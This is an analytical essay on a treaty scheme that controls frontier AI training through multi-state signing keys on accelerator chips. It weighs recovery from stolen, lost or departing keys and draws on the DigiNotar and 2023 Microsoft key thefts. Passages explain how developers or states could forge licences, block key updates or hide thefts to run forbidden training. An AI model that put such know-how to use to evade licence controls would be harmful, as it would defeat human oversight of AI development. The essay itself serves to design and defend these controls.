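A small licence would be a better compromise than letting the run continue during the appeal, which would protect the developer but defeat the purpose of stopping a dangerous run. With 1,000 of its accelerators for 30 days, the developer could do 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP of tests on the half-trained model to try to show that the finding was wrong. That is about 0.3% of the full run, too little to advance the training much even if the developer cheated. If the signatories had refused a developer before it started training, it would have a weaker claim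 to an interim licence, because it would have no half-trained model to defend.

States should also have to record their refusals, because a state could otherwise withhold a licence indefinitely and blame administrative delays. The treaty could require each signatory to answer every request by a deadline with either a licence or a signed refusal that gives reasons. If a state sent neither, the panel could treat its silence as a refusal without reasons and rule against it on that basis.

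Some reasons for withdrawing authorisation will be secret. A state may have learned from spies that a developer is working for a foreign army, and it will not tell the developer's lawyers. The panel could hear such evidence in private, with an independent lawyer to challenge it on the developer's behalf. Rival states might still refuse to show one another their intelligence, and the developer would then lose its authorisation because of evidence that nobody had tested.

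The signatories could give the panel a key and let its signature replace one missing state signature, so that a developer with two states on its side could still get a licence. This would make coercion harder, but it would also create a sixth key to steal and a small group of judges to bribe or threaten. To limit the danger, the chips could accept the panel's key only for small licences, such as the 30 days of testing. For a full run, the panel could order states that had refused without good reason to pay compensation. But if the payments were large, an honest government with worrying but incomplete evidence might sign to avoid paying.

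## Recovering from a stolen key, a lost key or a departing keyholder

Refusing a licence has no effect on a developer who can forge one. If thieves obtain enough signing keys, the signatories have to notice the theft, limit what the thieves can do, replace the keys and give honest owners new licences. An accelerator owner who is training a model with forged licences has a strong incentive not to install the key update.

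### A stolen issuing key

Suppose thieves have copied enough issuing keys to sign valid licences, but the root keys are safe. Recovery takes four steps, and each needs different people to cooperate:

1. Detect the theft. A forged licence need never leave the developer's building, so the signatories have to look for computing they did not approve. Inspectors could compare the licences on a few chips with the record of licences issued, if the host government lets them in.
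2. Contain the damage. The affected signatories stop using their keys and warn the others. The thieves still have their copies, so the chips must also stop accepting those keys, which normally takes the owner's help.
3. Replace the keys. The holders of the root keys certify new issuing keys. They should first find out how the thieves got in, or they may lose the new keys in the same way.
4. Reissue the licences. A forged signature looks exactly like a genuine one, so the signatories cancel every licence signed with the old keys and issue new ones to the chips in their registry. Honest owners will help because they want to keep computing.

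A dishonest owner can block the second step by never loading the new certificates. Petrie's security blocks have no clock, so they can't enforce an end date, but his variant with a licence counter could limit how many licences each certificate covers. If the limit were 60 consecutive half-day licences, stolen issuing keys would work for at most 30 days on each chip, even if the owner ignored every warning. To finish the whole run in that time, the thieves would need about 386,000 chips.

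This works only if the chip also limits the size of each licence, as in Chandra and colleagues' scheme. In Petrie's 2024 firmware design, the chip checks that the allowance is reasonable, but his only example of an unreasonable one is a negative number. His sample licence allows 10^15 clock cycles, about a week's work at 1.7 gigahertz. A thief with a minute's access to the key could instead sign a licence for 10^18 cycles, enough to run the chip for more than 18 years.

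### A stolen root key

Thieves with enough root keys can certify their own issuing keys, so the 60-licence limit no longer stops them. The signatories can detect the theft the same way as before, but it is much harder to contain.

In Petrie's firmware design, the chipmaker can replace the regulator's public key with an update, and a counter in the chip then blocks any return to the old version. But the owner has to install the update. For chips already sold, Petrie suggests requiring it by law, or making it a condition of the warranty or of easier approval for future purchases. Owners could use attestation to prove that the counter had moved. These incentives should work on a company that expects to keep buying chips, but probably not on a developer that already has 100,000 accelerators and can forge licences for all of them.

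If the key is in mask ROM, no update can replace it. The signatories have to find the affected chips and persuade the host government to seize them or cut off their electricity. The chipmaker has to make replacements with a new key, and honest owners have to hand over the old chips. If the host government is itself using the forged licences, the signatories can only put pressure on it.

Giving each batch of chips its own root key, as Petrie proposes, would make the recall smaller. Suppose one million chips are split into ten equal batches and, for simplicity, a licence needs only one signature. One stolen key then exposes 100,000 chips, which can still complete the 10^27 FLOP run in 116 days. The table compares other numbers of batches, assuming each key independently has a 2% chance of being stolen in a year.

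| Batches | Chips exposed by one theft | Time they need for 10^27 FLOP | Yearly chance of at least one theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 12 days | 2% |
| 10 | 100,000 | 116 days | 18% |
| 100 | 10,000 | 3.2 years | 87% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 32 years | Almost certain |

Every row averages 20,000 exposed chips a year. More batches make thefts smaller but more frequent, which is worthwhile because a few thousand chips are of little use for frontier training. However, each theft forces honest owners to give up working hardware. At $30,000 per replacement chip, replacing one of the ten batches would cost $3 billion, and the signatories should agree in advance who would pay.

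Mixing the batches among customers also helps, because one stolen key then unlocks only a tenth of any customer's chips. Three-of-five approval helps more, because thieves must steal three keys for the same batch. With ten batches, the yearly chance of that is about 0.08% if the thefts are independent.

### DigiNotar and the Dutch government

DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, issued certificates for ordinary websites and for many of the Dutch government's computers. In 2011 an intruder used its systems to issue at least 531 false certificates. Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues reconstructed the break-in for the security company Fox-IT in *Black Tulip* (2012).

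The intruder entered through DigiNotar's public web servers on 17 June and eventually took over all eight servers that managed its certificate authorities. The private keys were in an HSM, and staff had to activate them with smart cards. But some servers signed lists of revoked certificates automatically, which required an active key. The intruder could have used any key left active. DigiNotar had almost no records of when the cards had been in use. It reported that one card, for an authority serving shop payment systems, had stayed in a vault throughout.

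On 19 July DigiNotar's staff repaired an automatic test that compared issued certificates with the office's records, and the test revealed the forgeries. DigiNotar revoked the ones it found, hired a security firm, and by the end of the month believed the incident was over. But it had missed a certificate for Google's websites, which an attacker used to intercept traffic from about 300,000 internet addresses, 95% of them in Iran. On 28 August a Gmail user posted a warning from Google's Chrome browser, which makes an extra check on Google's certificates.

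DigiNotar could not use the servers' logs to find the remaining forgeries, because the logs were on the same machines and the intruder had tampered with them. A false certificate could also have had the same serial number as a genuine one. DigiNotar therefore changed its online checking service on 1 September to reject every certificate that was not on a list of known good ones. Licence signatories could do the same from the start, using their registry of chips and a record of licences stored on separate computers.

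According to Tweede Kamer's *Informatie- en communicatietechnologie (ICT)* (2011), a letter from two ministers to the Dutch parliament, DigiNotar never told the government about the break-in. Officials heard of a possible problem from their German counterparts on 29 August. On 2 September they learned that the government's own certificates might be affected, and that night the cabinet took over the company's certificate systems.

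The government no longer trusted DigiNotar, but it could not revoke the company's certificates immediately. The ministers wrote that tens of thousands were in use, and that revoking them abruptly could disrupt automatic data exchange between computers. DutchNews' *Diginotar hack almost closed down government websites* (2011) reported that most government sites had come close to a blackout.

Microsoft was preparing an update that would make Windows reject all of DigiNotar's certificates. Forstrom (2011), in *More on Microsoft's response to the DigiNotar compromise*, announced that Microsoft would delay the update in the Netherlands for a week at the Dutch government's explicit request, although users there could install it by hand. An engineer at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, asked for a complete list of DigiNotar's authorities. He warned that without one, Firefox might block too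 much and make the government's move to new certificates harder.

DigiNotar's government certificates remained valid until 28 September, 25 days after the government publicly withdrew its trust. A further round of revocations in November excluded the tax administration's certificates, because the agency had added other safeguards and accepted the remaining risk. In a commentary, the Institute for Information Law (IViR) in Amsterdam asked how officials had weighed continuity against the danger from compromised certificates.

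A state whose own licence key leaked would have the same reason to ask for a delay, especially if many of its data centres depended on that key. In 25 days the example cluster could do 2.2 × 10^26 FLOP. The Dutch government accepted a risk mainly to its own citizens, but a signatory that asked for a delay would impose much of the risk on the other four. A signatory could avoid needing a delay by storing a certified spare issuing key in a different building, with different staff and software, so that it could start reissuing licences the same day.

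### The Microsoft key that should have retired

In 2023 hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft key to forge the digital tokens that let people into their email. They read the mail of the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China, among others, and took about 60,000 emails from the State Department. According to the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and intended to retire it in March 2021.

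Microsoft still replaced this type of key by hand. In 2021 the procedure contributed to a major outage, and the company stopped replacing the keys altogether. It had no automatic alert for active keys that were too old. The key was also supposed to work only for consumer accounts, but a software flaw made business and government email accept it.

Signatories would feel the same temptation to postpone replacing a key, because a mistake might visibly stop 100,000 accelerators, while any theft the replacement prevented would go unseen. Certificates that expire after a fixed number of licences would make postponement harder, because the chips would stop if nobody supplied the next certificate.

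The State Department discovered the intrusion before Microsoft did. Its analysts had written a rule called "Big Yellow Taxi" to detect unusual access to mailboxes. The rule relied on a log that Microsoft provided only with a premium subscription. The analysts contacted Microsoft on 16 June 2023, and ten days later the company realised that the hackers were making their own tokens. The Commerce Department lacked that subscription, so it could not examine the full history of the intrusion into its own accounts.

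Microsoft could contain the theft on its own because it controlled which keys its servers accepted. After it invalidated the key, any further use had to come from the hackers, which helped investigators trace them. Licence signatories do not control which keys the accelerators accept.

Microsoft investigated 46 possible explanations for the theft, including a dishonest insider and a quantum computer. In September 2023 it published a blog post that blamed a file saved when a signing system crashed. It soon realised it had no evidence that any such file contained the key, and told the Cyber Safety Review Board so in November. It corrected the post only on 12 March 2024, after the Board had repeatedly asked about it. When the Board finished its review, Microsoft still did not know how the hackers had obtained the key.

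The Board considered a theft by unknown means far more serious than one with a known cause, because the victim cannot tell whether it has fixed the weakness that allowed the theft. A signatory in that position should keep its new key in a different room, with new HSMs, different computers and probably different staff. The other signatories might reasonably insist on this before accepting the new key.

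### Losing every key

An attacker who wanted to stop AI training might destroy the keys instead of stealing them. As Petrie warned, losing every key would disable the chips permanently. Under three-of-five approval, losing three states' keys would be enough. A war or a faulty update to an HSM model used by several states could cause that loss. At the rental price assumed earlier, leaving a million chips idle would cost $48 million a day.

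Ordinary guidance pays less attention to this danger. In its December 2025 draft, NIST lists confidentiality and integrity, but not availability, as the protections a private signing key needs. An organisation that loses a signing key can usually generate another and get a certificate for it. The signatories cannot replace a root key built into chips this way, so they need backups.

Every full backup of a key makes loss less likely and theft more likely. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of being destroyed in a year and a 0.5% chance of being stolen, all independent. With three copies, the chance of losing them all is one in a million, but the chance that thieves get at least one rises to about 1.5%.

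Splitting the backup into shares works better. If a state divides its key into five shares, any three of which can restore it, and each share faces the same risks, the chance of losing the key is about one in 100,000. The chance that thieves get three shares is about one in 800,000. The state still has to protect the HSM that uses the complete key, and its officials must practise restoring the key, because an untested backup may not work.

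An emergency key for use after a disaster would be harder to control. A chip cannot detect whether a signature is missing because a key was lost or because a keyholder refused to sign, so the emergency key would work in both cases and its holders would in effect be additional signatories. If the designers include one, they could divide it among states outside the main group and require, say, seven of nine to agree.

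States could also destroy their keys on purpose. If three of the five did so during a dispute, their refusal to sign would become a shutdown that no later government could reverse. Threatening this would be frightening, but a state with many accelerators would also be threatening itself.

### When a keyholder leaves

A signatory that leaves the agreement keeps its private key. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a member withdraw on three months' notice. The example cluster could complete 78% of its run in that time, so a licensing treaty would need to specify which licences a departing state may still sign.

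Chips with fixed keys would still count a departing state's signature after the notice period. Under three-of-five approval, the other four states could carry on without it, but it could also join two of them in approving a run that the treaty forbids. If the rule required all five signatures, its departure would stop every chip. On chips with an updatable list of signers, there is a way to remove the key. When joining, each state could sign a message that removes its own key and deposit that message with the others. The chip should accept the message only if all four remaining states also sign it, the same rule as for replacing a signatory against its will.

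A company that goes bankrupt can lose control of its key. When a court declared DigiNotar bankrupt on 20 September 2011, the government certificates had not yet been revoked, so its systems had to keep running while its customers moved away. The state had already appointed a director to manage this. If a chipmaker failed, its administrators might treat the firmware-signing key as an asset to sell, and a developer could buy the company to get it. Chipmakers in the scheme should therefore agree in advance that the signatories can take over the key before any sale.

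A company that buys another can let an intruder into its own network. Microsoft bought Affirmed Networks, a telecommunications software company, in 2020. Microsoft believes the hackers behind the 2023 theft had already compromised the computer of an Affirmed engineer, who later used it on Microsoft's network. The hackers entered that network in 2021. Microsoft thinks the two intrusions were probably connected, although it has no direct evidence.

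The break-up of a state is the hardest case. When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, Ukraine had the world's third-largest nuclear arsenal on its territory, but the launch codes stayed in Moscow. Ukraine had missile engineers and factories, and might eventually have bypassed the controls. Instead, it agreed to give up the warheads in return for security assurances and economic help, and sent the last of them to Russia in 1996.

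A new state with 100,000 accelerators and no signing key would be in a similar position but have less time to negotiate, because idle accelerators quickly lose their value. Russia's later invasion of Ukraine, despite the assurances, might also lead the state to attack the licence check instead of bargaining.

The old state's key could also end up in two countries. Suppose seven officers hold smart cards, any three of which can activate the key. If the country splits and four officers join one side and three the other, each side can sign in the old state's name, provided it has an HSM or a backup. The chips will accept signatures from both. If the rule requires five cards, neither side can sign. Requiring four ensures that exactly one side can, as long as every officer keeps their card and chooses a side, but the other signatories might not recognise that side as the successor. Russia took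 over the Soviet seat at the United Nations with the support of most of the other former republics, and the signatories would have to make a similar political decision about the key.

### Destroyed keys and hidden thefts

A departing state might promise to destroy its key, but it could not prove it had done so, because witnesses cannot rule out a hidden copy, either then or at the key ceremony. An elliptic-curve private key is only 32 bytes long, short enough to write on a piece of paper. Inspectors who count warheads have a much easier job, because plutonium is scarce and hard to make.

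The signatories should therefore aim to make any surviving copies useless. Chips can reject the old key if their owners install the update. If the five states hold shares of a single key and any three shares can sign, the key becomes unusable once three honest states destroy their shares, because the remaining two are too few to sign.

The theft of a key can be as hard to prove as its destruction, and a state has several reasons to hide a theft. Announcing it would embarrass the government and might stop its own data centres. The other signatories could demand to inspect its most secret facilities, or suspend its vote. Investigators may also want the thieves to believe that nobody has noticed. Conversely, a state could invent a theft to explain a forbidden licence that it had secretly signed.

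To encourage honesty, the treaty could let any state suspend its own key at once without giving a reason, and punish only concealment. The scheme could tolerate the suspension of one of the five keys, since at the 95% response rate assumed earlier, the chance of getting three signatures in time would drop from 99.9% to 98.6%. With two keys suspended it would drop to 86%, so the states would have to replace suspended keys quickly.

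A hidden theft is most dangerous when the thief is another signatory. Aarne and Petrie warn of a similar case, in which a state secretly escapes the rules on its own chips and then vetoes the repair. Suppose State D has stolen the keys of A and B. With those and its own key, it can license any run under three-of-five approval. If A discovers the theft and asks for a new key, D can veto the request under a unanimity rule. The expiry date on the chips' firmware doesn't help either, because D's three signatures are also enough to extend the old version for its own data centres.

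Without using its veto, D could approve the new keys, wait for everyone else to install them, and keep its own chips on the old ones. Aarne and Petrie point out that if chips cannot return to older firmware, a state could delay an update until the others had installed it, and would then be the only one able to break the new rules.

Requiring four signatures to change the list of signers would be safer than requiring either three or five. With only three keys, D could not rewrite the list for everyone, and the other four states could replace the stolen keys without its consent. However, any two states could block a legitimate change to the list. The new list would also not reach the chips that D was hiding.

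Aarne and Petrie think an agreement could survive the discovery of a violation if the cheating state had not gained too large an advantage. They suggest that the cheating state could accept more intrusive inspections for a time, but add that finding one secret data centre would make other states wonder how many more there were. After a key theft, the registry would at least limit the search to chips that still accept the stolen keys, because forged licences work only on those chips.
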